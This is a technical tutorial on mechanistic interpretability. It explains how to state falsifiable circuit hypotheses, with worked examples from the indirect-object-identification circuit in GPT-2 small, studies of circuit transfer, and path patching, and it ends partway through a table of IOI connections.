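# Writing Falsifiable Circuit Hypotheses

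## What a circuit hypothesis claims and when it can fail

A circuit hypothesis is a claim about how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. It specifies which parts of the network produce the behaviour, what information passes between them and what they compute. Such hypotheses are part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain networks from their internal computations as well as their inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field usually study transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

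A circuit hypothesis usually begins informally. A researcher notices that part of the network seems to respond to a pattern, such as repeated words, and builds an explanation around it. The explanation may well be right, but nobody can test it until the researcher states what should happen in a given experiment and which outcome would count against the explanation.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the token that comes next. For every position in the sequence it maintains a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts out as the sum of two others, one that encodes which token stands there and one that encodes the position. Each layer of the network then adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from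 the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k(x))\right)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h_0$ stands for the starting vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the contributions of the two kinds of machinery in layer $k$. ($h'_k$ is the stream midway through the layer, once attention has added its share.) The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because the end result is a sum, researchers can take it apart term by term, which is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to circuit analysis.

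Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three kinds of vector from the stream: a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The query and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, or "attends to", and the values determine what it copies from them.

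A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often credit it with jobs such as recalling facts. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

We can draw this as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLP layers. Arrows run from each component to the later components that read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph has 144 heads plus the MLP layers, and more nodes if each token position gets its own.

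### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit hypothesis claims that a subgraph of the network's computational graph, called a circuit, produces a particular behaviour. Researchers can test this claim by ablation. They remove the information a component carries by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs) with zero, an average or its value on another prompt, then measure how much the behaviour suffers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) also uses ablation to define a circuit as a function, whose output is whatever the model returns when every node outside the circuit is ablated.

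Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measures the change in output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes ablation as a special case of this operation and gives a small example. The experimenter runs a model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" with one component's activation replaced by its stored value. If the model's preference shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The patch doesn't test for information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

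It is easy to read too much into a successful patch. For example, overwriting the vector for "France" with the one for "Italy" before the first layer would produce "Rome" because it turns one prompt into the other, so the result would not show how the model looks up a capital.

### The story told of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that does not repeat. The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object (IO), and "John" is the subject (S). They labeled the two occurrences of "John" S1 and S2, and the last position before the prediction END. They made their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items.

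"Interpretability in the Wild" measured the behaviour mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts the mean difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so a difference of 3.56 means that the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's own probability averaged 49%, since the model also assigns some probability to other words.

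The informal explanation is that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the one left over. Wang and colleagues assign these steps to groups of attention heads: some detect the repetition, some steer later heads away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The baseline figures show that there is a behaviour to explain, but they are not evidence for this explanation, because any procedure that picks the right name would score just as well.

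### Where, what and how

A circuit hypothesis makes three claims, about where in the network the computation happens, what each part represents, and what algorithm the parts carry out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinctions and requires a mechanistic explanation to include a circuit, an algorithm, and a mapping from the circuit's activations to the algorithm's variables.

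Patching and ablation mainly provide evidence about where in a model a computation happens. Automated methods have the same limitation. According to *S^3martCirc* (2026), most methods that search for circuits by optimising a mask over components capture which components matter but not how they contribute.

In the IOI circuit, locating the heads that matter did not settle what information they pass on. Patching identified four heads that influence where the name-copying heads attend. These four attend mostly to the second "John", so they could be passing on the name "John" as one to avoid. The same observations would also fit if they were passing on the position where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues therefore built prompts that kept one signal the same and reversed the other relative to the original prompt. Both signals mattered, but position had the larger effect.

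The result was more lopsided for the heads further upstream that detect the repetition. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' output from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the steering heads. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. These heads therefore pass along a position in the sentence, and "discards the repeated name" describes that signal poorly. Identifying the heads would not have been enough to show what information they pass along.

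Some of the account still has less evidence behind it than its wording suggests. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not check whether the weights of the repetition-detecting heads copy positional information, as the hypothesis requires. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, so their claim about location covers only attention heads. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

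The algorithm is a separate question, and Wang and colleagues state it in two ways. In one version, the model outputs whichever name is not the subject of the last clause. In the other, it drops repeated names and outputs what remains. The two rules agree on every ordinary IOI prompt, so no test on those prompts can separate them. They give different results when the other name also occurs twice, for example when a sentence about Mary's good day is inserted between the two clauses. The subject rule still yields "Mary", while the repetition rule leaves no name. On such prompts GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% on control prompts where the extra sentence was about John. This counts against the subject rule, but the repetition rule, taken literally, cannot explain why the model still preferred the right name in the remaining cases.

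Studies of other behaviours support the same conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the results of causal tracing, a patching method for locating where a model recalls a fact, do not indicate which layer to edit to change that fact. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could enumerate every candidate explanation, and found that the same circuit had several valid interpretations.

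### What makes a hypothesis falsifiable

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable, concerns the model itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, and traces an unbroken causal chain from input to output. They also say that an explanation's intermediate steps should match the model's intermediate activations, in addition to its outputs matching. This makes a hypothesis easier to refute, because it can fail at any stated step instead of only at the final answer.

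Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, objected that researchers were relying on persuasive pictures instead of tests. Among other methods, they criticized saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. They cited an experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the experimenters randomized all the network's weights. The output of such a method hardly depends on the model, so it will support almost any intuition about the model.

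Leavitt and Morcos show what they want instead by strengthening one hypothesis in steps. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which each respond to one kind of thing, such as curves.

The very weak version of the hypothesis holds that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of what deep networks do. No evidence could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation.

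The weak version adds the prediction that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This claim can fail, because they might not find any. But finding some is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. Some could turn up by chance, the hypothesis sets no baseline for how many to expect, and they might exist even if the network doesn't use them.

A causal experiment can test the average version. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on test data, then ablating feature-selective neurons should lower that accuracy. This wording replaces "important" with "necessary" and "function" with test accuracy. It does not yet rule out the possibility that damage to almost any neuron would lower accuracy a little.

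The strong version closes that gap and adds a competing hypothesis. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on samples containing round objects, with larger losses for more selective neurons. If the network instead relies on features spread across many neurons, removing a direction that represents curves (a weighted combination of neurons) should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons does. We can decide between the hypotheses by comparing the sizes of the two effects, using the loss from removing single neurons as the baseline.

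Leavitt and Morcos say this last version separates necessity from sufficiency, which seems overstated. Both experiments remove something, so they test only whether the network needs what was removed. Testing whether the selective neurons are sufficient on their own requires a different experiment, such as ablating everything else.

Strengthening a hypothesis can change the conclusion. The weak hypothesis, that feature-selective neurons exist, is true. But Leavitt and Morcos describe ablation studies in which highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones, and at least one study of language tasks that found the opposite. In their own earlier experiments, they trained networks to be less selective for particular classes of input. The networks performed about as well as before, and sometimes better.

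Claims about the IOI circuit can be ranked by strength in the same way. "Detecting repetition is central to how GPT-2 small handles names" is very weak. "Some heads attend from the second John to the first" is a prediction that certain heads exist. "Ablating those heads lowers the logit difference" is a causal claim. The experiment that altered positions and names tests a strong hypothesis, because a head carrying the name would have given the opposite result from a head carrying the position.

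### How circuit work measures up in 2026

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply Leavitt and Morcos's standard to current research. They rate the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than heat maps and similar aids, but say that many claims still fall short. Intervening on a supposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Different features can also appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. In their view, a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

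Their evidence comes largely from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into candidate features. They do not rate circuits separately, so their verdict may not apply to circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) offers more direct evidence. In a preregistered study, Mahale ran circuit discovery on the same system under many combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. The median overlap between two of the resulting circuits was 4%, measured as shared elements divided by all elements in either circuit. Two competent analysts could therefore report almost entirely different circuits and each defend their choice of settings.

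*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses the IOI circuit as an example of the problem. It argues that the bare statement that a circuit implements IOI is meaningful, but that a sceptical reader cannot tell whether its proponent has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It proposes fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim that misses its threshold with a weaker one. This criticism is fair when applied to the bare statement, but a little hard on the research behind it. Wang and colleagues did define quantitative criteria for their circuit, and they reported that it failed the most demanding tests. However, they did not set numerical thresholds for passing, and required only that scores be "small" or "high".

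Other proposals would also have researchers write more down. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that accounts of minimal circuits can mislead when key checks are missing, and proposes a checklist and a language model to look for evidence on each item. Barez and colleagues begin their evaluation protocol by specifying the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success. Sharkey and colleagues say the field has often confused hypotheses with conclusions, and would treat every description of a component as provisional until it has yielded good predictions.

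### The parts of a written hypothesis

A circuit hypothesis that an experiment could refute has nine parts:

- Scope: the model, the prompts and the behaviour that the claim covers.
- Components and paths: the units that do the work, the token positions at which they do it, and the routes between them.
- Variables: the quantities that the components represent, such as the position of the repeated name.
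- Computation: the rules that produce each variable from the others, and the output from the variables.
- Intervention: the activations that the experimenter will replace, and what will replace them.
- Metric: the number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit difference.
- Prediction: the direction and approximate size of the change that the intervention should cause.
- Refuting result: an outcome, named in advance, that would count against the hypothesis.
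- Rivals: other accounts that would produce the same evidence, and the experiments on which they disagree.

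## Scope: the model, the prompts and the behaviour

An experiment tests a circuit in one model, on one set of prompts. The scope of a hypothesis is how far the claim extends beyond that model and those prompts. Unless the scope is stated, nobody can tell whether a failure on new prompts refutes the hypothesis or falls outside it.

### Why the prompts are part of the claim

A component can appear to do one job on a narrow set of prompts and turn out to do a different one on a wider set. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example by preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They found ten neurons that respond strongly at the subject's position when the subject is plural. One of them averages 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on singular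 nouns.

The neuron detects plurals, and a value near zero means only that no plural is there. Yao and colleagues also ran the model on 144 words that are not nouns, and the neuron averaged −0.1 on those as well. Agreement prompts always have a noun in that position, so they could not have shown on their own whether the neuron detects plurals or encodes number, with a value near zero meaning "singular".

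IOI prompts are similarly narrow, since each uses two names and repeats one of them. Evidence from them does not support claims about names in general, let alone about grammar.

### What a scope statement must fix

A scope statement for the IOI circuit could read as follows:

- Model and checkpoint: GPT-2 small, in its released form.
- Templates and word lists: 15 templates, filled at random from fixed lists of names, places and items, with every name a single token.
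- Prompt length: a sentence or two.
- Prompts the model gets wrong: included (they make up 0.7% of the total).
- Output: the logit difference between the two names.
- No claim: prompts with three people, names of several tokens, languages other than English, or both names repeated.

The checkpoint matters because a mechanism can change while the behaviour stays much the same. Pythia-1b chose the right verb form in 99.0% of sentence pairs after 2,000 training steps and in 94.8% at the end of training. Yao and colleagues scored each attention head by its effect on agreement at both points. The highest-scoring head at step 2,000, in layer 15, fell from 49% to 4% by the end, while a head in layer 13 that had hardly mattered rose to 67%. A hypothesis that names either head but not the checkpoint could be true of one version of the model and false of another.

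Single-token names give all prompts from a template the same length, so an experimenter can patch activations position by position. But they also limit the claim, sometimes to certain models. For example, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied addition in only one of their three models because the other two split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

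Whether to include prompts the model gets wrong hardly matters for ordinary IOI prompts. It matters a lot when the sentence mentions a third person, because GPT-2 small then gets only 61% of prompts right. If we drop the other 39%, we explain only how the model succeeds, which is reasonable but is a different claim from one about all three-person prompts.

The choice of output also narrows the claim. The logit difference between two names cancels out anything that raises both logits equally. The IOI circuit may therefore explain why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not why it predicts a name rather than a word like "the".

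Researchers should write down the exclusions before running the test. If they exclude three-person prompts only after the circuit has failed on them, they have refuted the original hypothesis and replaced it with a narrower one.

### On average, on nearly every prompt, or on one prompt

The weakest kind of claim is about an average, for example that the circuit reproduces at least 80% of the model's mean logit difference on these templates. A fresh sample from the same distribution refutes this if the circuit's mean falls below 80% of the model's by more than sampling error. No single prompt can refute it, and even a template on which the circuit fails completely may not. That depends on how often the template appears, so the template frequencies are part of the scope. Suppose the full model's logit difference is the same on ten templates, and the circuit reproduces 95% of it on nine and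 none on the tenth. The average is about 86% if the templates are equally frequent, but about 48% if the tenth supplies half the prompts.

A stronger claim is that the circuit works on nearly every prompt. This claim needs a threshold for passing on a single prompt and a minimum share of prompts that must pass. For example, the circuit might have to reproduce at least 80% of the logit difference on at least 95% of prompts. If exactly 95% of prompts passed, we would expect about ten failures among 200 fresh prompts. Twenty or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time, so that many would be strong evidence against the claim. If the claim is instead that the circuit works on every prompt, a single clear counterexample refutes it.

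Scores for single prompts can mislead, however. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each prompt in one agreement template in GPT-2 small. Most of these circuits reproduced the model well, but in one case the error was about 20 times as large as the effect to be explained. The extreme scores came mostly from prompts where that effect was close to zero, because dividing by it inflated a modest error. The absolute errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on others. A claim about nearly every prompt should therefore include a minimum effect for a prompt to count, or state the permitted error in the units of the metric.

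The third kind of claim is that a circuit explains why the model gave a particular answer to a single prompt. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, call such a circuit a query circuit, as opposed to a capability circuit, which covers a whole task. Query circuits are harder to find because errors can't average out over many prompts. Query circuits found by a standard search, with 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges (connections between components), recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on a single IOI prompt. A capability circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset.

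Wu and Barez improve on this by paraphrasing the question several times, finding a circuit for each version and keeping the one that best reproduces the model's response to the original question. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered an average of about 60% of its performance on a question. The standard search needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

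That 60% is a weak test, though, because the circuit was chosen using the same score, and more paraphrases can only raise it. Wu and Barez did check whether the procedure merely picks circuits that score well by chance. In one IOI case, they compared circuits with a budget of 500 edges each and found 66 edges common to all of them, which suggests a shared core.

A claim about one prompt has to be tested with a new intervention on that prompt, because results on other prompts can't refute it. For example, we could take the replacement activations from a counterfactual prompt that wasn't used to find the circuit. If the circuit no longer reproduces the answer, the claim fails, or at best holds only for the original counterfactual.

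### How far circuits carry over

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They built 32 variants of four tasks:

- IOI (7 variants).
- Entity binding (17), where the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them.
- Addition (5).
- Sequence completion (3), where it continues a repeated pattern.

The researchers compared prompt variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of names, the word order or the use of letters in place of names. For each variant, an automated search ranked the model's edges on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The researchers then scored each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from others. They used normalised faithfulness, where a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches a model with everything ablated.

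Some loss is expected from chance alone, so Rai and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random resamples of its test prompts, with replacement, and scored the same circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor so that the two scores differed by no more than this amount in 95% of the repetitions. The median floor was 5.6 points, where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1. They counted a transfer as a failure if the imported circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' floors.

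Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits transferred well in only one direction. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the native circuit scored 0.93. The circuit for the eighth object showed no loss on questions about the first. One mechanism may contain the other here, or the two may only overlap, so Rai and colleagues count only the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

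Three of those seven come from replacing the names in IOI with "Person X" and "Person Y". After this change, circuits did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, while the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, while the names' own circuit scored 0.73. The model still gets 99.8% of the letter prompts right, so the problem can't be detected from its accuracy.

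I would not conclude from this that GPT-2 small handles names and letters by different mechanisms. The noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. Rai and colleagues also report a circuit found only on prompts where the repeated name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". That circuit scored 0.77 on letters, only 6 points below the letter circuit. It also scored higher than the general name circuit on the general name prompts, 0.85 to 0.73. Part of the failure may therefore be due to a weak general name circuit.

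The score became meaningless for one further pair, two-object entity binding in Qwen with lettered boxes and with coloured boxes. On the coloured boxes, the full model scored almost the same as the fully ablated one. Normalised faithfulness divides by the difference between those two scores, so the noise floor was about 122 points, and the lettered-box circuit scored 2.49. No plausible shortfall could have counted as a failure, and Rai and colleagues left the pair out. Qwen got only 57% of the coloured-box prompts right, so there was little behaviour for a circuit to explain.

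A good score on a varied set of prompts does not show that the prompts share a mechanism either. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each task's own circuit. About 98% of its edges also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had probably just combined them. With a cruder search method, this did not happen for two of nine task pairs.

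### Rephrased prompts

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly. They took 1,000 agreement prompts built from different templates, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and measured how many edges the circuits shared. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits for IOI and a year-comparison task, and the same was true in a second model, Pythia-160M.

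Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. That seems too pessimistic for agreement, where many templates fell into only two groups. Low overlap is also weaker evidence than failed transfer, because circuits with different edges can perform the same function. The evidence is weaker still for IOI in GPT-2 small, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, did not reach the accuracy required elsewhere in the study.

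Wu and colleagues give one example of failed transfer, in which they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". In the full model, the right verb forms for the second prompt were more probable than the wrong ones by 0.12. With the borrowed circuit, they were less probable by 0.22. Wu and colleagues say that the circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb forms. But the activations outside the circuit came from a counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which itself makes those forms more likely. The paper doesn't report the score for that prompt alone, so the borrowed circuit may simply have failed to restore the right answer.

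Training a sparse model, one with few non-zero weights, did not merge the circuits for different templates. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, average overlap between templates was 37% in an ordinary model and 31% in a sparse model of similar quality.

Both groups of researchers would set a task's boundaries according to how the model computes its answers. Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit for each cluster. In all seven pairs that had failed both ways, the clustering largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two for random groupings. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

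This is a sensible way to propose a scope, but if the scope is "the prompts on which this circuit works", no prompt can refute the hypothesis. The researcher has to describe the prompts by something visible in the text, such as letters in place of names, and then test the circuit on new prompts that fit the description.

### A circuit that mostly carried over

The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b did much better. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, which they identified using sentences like "The guard near the doctors". To test it, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the same sentence with "guards" as its subject. They measured how far this shifted the model's verb preference, as a percentage of the shift produced by changing the noun itself.

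The result was 83% on the original template, 78% to 89% on three other templates and 82% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. Adding adjectives, opening phrases or a longer phrase before the verb gave 81% to 88%. New subject nouns gave 82%, and 36 new pairs of verb forms gave 85%.

The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The figure dropped to 42%, and on average the model still preferred the original verb form after the swap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons near the output may work only directly after a noun phrase. The last word of that phrase need not be a noun, because the circuit scored 80% on sentences like "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb. A narrower hypothesis is that the circuit controls agreement when the verb comes straight after the complete subject phrase. This would need testing on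 new sentences, because it was based on the results from the old ones.

These results are compatible with the low overlap between templates in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues tested whether a new search returns the same edges. Yao and colleagues used a different model, kept one circuit fixed, and tested whether it still controls the verb. Testing a fixed circuit is more relevant to a hypothesis that names particular components.

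Yao and colleagues also state that their circuit covers only one route from subject to verb. They report that another head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal too.

### Rewriting an overbroad claim

The hypothesis "the model finds indirect objects with these heads" doesn't specify the model or the prompts, so it also covers sentences such as "The teacher handed the girl a book", where no name repeats. It may also describe the wrong behaviour. One of the IOI variants that Rai and colleagues built uses passive prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by". The answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver, not the indirect object. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.55 on these, and the circuit found on the passive prompts themselves scored 0.52. Both scores are low, but they are consistent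 with a mechanism that picks the name that doesn't repeat, whatever its grammatical role.

A scoped version could read as follows, with 80% as an example of a threshold:

> In the released GPT-2 small, the listed heads reproduce at least 80% of the model's mean logit difference between the two names when we replace the outputs of all other heads with averages and leave the MLP layers intact. The claim covers prompts drawn equally from the 15 templates, with two random single-token names, one of which appears twice. It includes prompts that the model gets wrong. It does not cover prompts with letter labels instead of names, a third person, names longer than one token, or both names repeated. It also does not explain why the model predicts a name at all.

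## Components, token positions and the paths between them

A list of attention heads shows which parts of a model matter, but not how information moves between them. To make a connection testable, a researcher has to state which component sends the information, at which token position, which component receives it, and whether the receiver uses it in its queries, keys or values. For example, one connection in the IOI circuit is "head 8.6 writes to the residual stream at END, and head 9.9 uses that output in its query at the same position". The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

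### Choosing the unit

The units of a circuit hypothesis can be as large as layers or as small as neurons. Large units keep the hypothesis short, but one unit often does several unrelated jobs. Researchers can split a unit without changing what the model computes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) divides attention layers into heads, sequences into token positions, and activations into the part along chosen directions and the remainder. Each split allows a narrower claim, for example that only one head in a layer matters.

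For MLP layers, the main choice is between neurons and learned features. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer using rarely active units called features. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, but they vary between training runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that some features are near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 94% of these near copies reappeared when training started from a different random state, compared with about 9% of the other features.

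A hypothesis about one of those other features therefore has to specify the transcoder, because another transcoder would probably not contain the same feature. A feature is still sometimes a better choice than a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best-matching feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

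### Positions and routes

The same head runs at every token position but may matter at only one. Automated searches often add up a connection's scores across positions, which can hide this. A large positive score at one position can cancel a large negative score at another, and many small scores can outweigh a single large one. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured the effect of cancellation for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the model's connections with and without cancellation, and 17% of the top 1% differed, compared with only 4% when they used the same method on different samples of prompts.

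Roles are better than numbers for naming positions because prompts vary in length. The IOI circuit uses the roles IO, S1, S2 and END, plus S1+1 for the word after the first "John" ("went" in the store example). Haklay and colleagues extend this to roles that cover several tokens, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject.

Queries and keys determine where a head attends and values determine what it copies, so a claim that a component affects a head should specify which of the three it acts through. The architecture rules out some routes. For example, a component acting at END cannot change the key or value at "Mary", because information never flows backwards in the sequence.

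### A hypothesis as a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write a hypothesis about location as four objects:

- A computational graph $\mathcal{G}$ of the model, divided into the chosen units.
- A set $P$ of important paths from the input to the output.
- A measure of dissimilarity $\delta$ between two outputs, such as the absolute difference between two numbers.
- A joint distribution $D$ over pairs of prompts, each with a reference prompt $x_r$ and a counterfactual prompt $x_c$.

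The claim is that if we run the model on $x_r$ but feed $x_c$ to every path outside $P$, the output will not change.

Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer's residual stream. The network computes

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input appears four times, once for each path to the output. To change one path without affecting the others, we give each path its own copy of the input:

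$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

Here $x_3$ passes through both layers, $x_2$ only through the second, $x_1$ only through the first, and $x_0$ through neither. If all four copies are equal, this is the original network.

Suppose we think that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output. Then the path through both layers is unimportant, and we can give it the counterfactual input while the other three keep the reference input:

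$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big)$$

If the hypothesis is right, this equals $G(x_r)$. Ordinary activation patching would be a less clean test because it replaces the whole output of $f_0$, which also changes what the first layer adds directly to the output. A large effect would therefore not show which route was responsible.

When several paths are unimportant, they all receive the same counterfactual prompt. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs. If each received a different counterfactual prompt, the average might not match what any real prompt would produce, and the rest of the network could behave oddly. Using one prompt also lets paths whose effects cancel count as unimportant together, even if each has a large effect alone.

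A path can go through or around each attention or MLP layer, so each layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, which gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths before we separate heads or token positions. In practice, researchers specify families of paths, such as all those that enter a certain head through its query.

### How much the paths explain

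Few hypotheses about real networks leave the output exactly unchanged, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average unexplained effect:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]$$

They compare it with the average total effect, which is the change from giving the counterfactual prompt to every path:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right]$$

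The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$. It is 100% if the output never changes. It can be negative because a bad hypothesis may change the output more than replacing the whole prompt does.

For an illustration with invented numbers, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = \max(0, z - 6)$, and let $\delta$ be the absolute difference. We test the claim that the path through both layers is unimportant on three pairs of inputs:

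| $x_r$ | $x_c$ | $G(x_r)$ | $G(x_c)$ | $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ | Unexplained effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The average unexplained effect is 8/3 and the average total effect is 8, so the hypothesis explains 67% of the total effect. If we had required 90%, it would have failed.

The result depends on the inputs. If none were larger than 2, the second layer would always output zero and the same hypothesis would explain 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore make the input distribution part of the hypothesis and claim nothing about prompts outside it.

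### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in a simpler form, which tests one connection at a time. Their counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. To test whether one head affects another head's query, they:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output taken from the counterfactual prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs.
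3. Record the query that the receiving head would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only that query, and let everything after it respond normally.

A large drop in the logit difference means the connection matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later proposed the reverse test, in which they replace everything except the important paths and expect no change.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward, looking at each stage for heads that affect the ones they had already found. The table lists the main connections and, for each one, a result that would have refuted it.

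| Sending heads | Where they act | What they affect | Result that would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | END | The logits | Patching their direct path to the logits leaves the logit difference unchanged |
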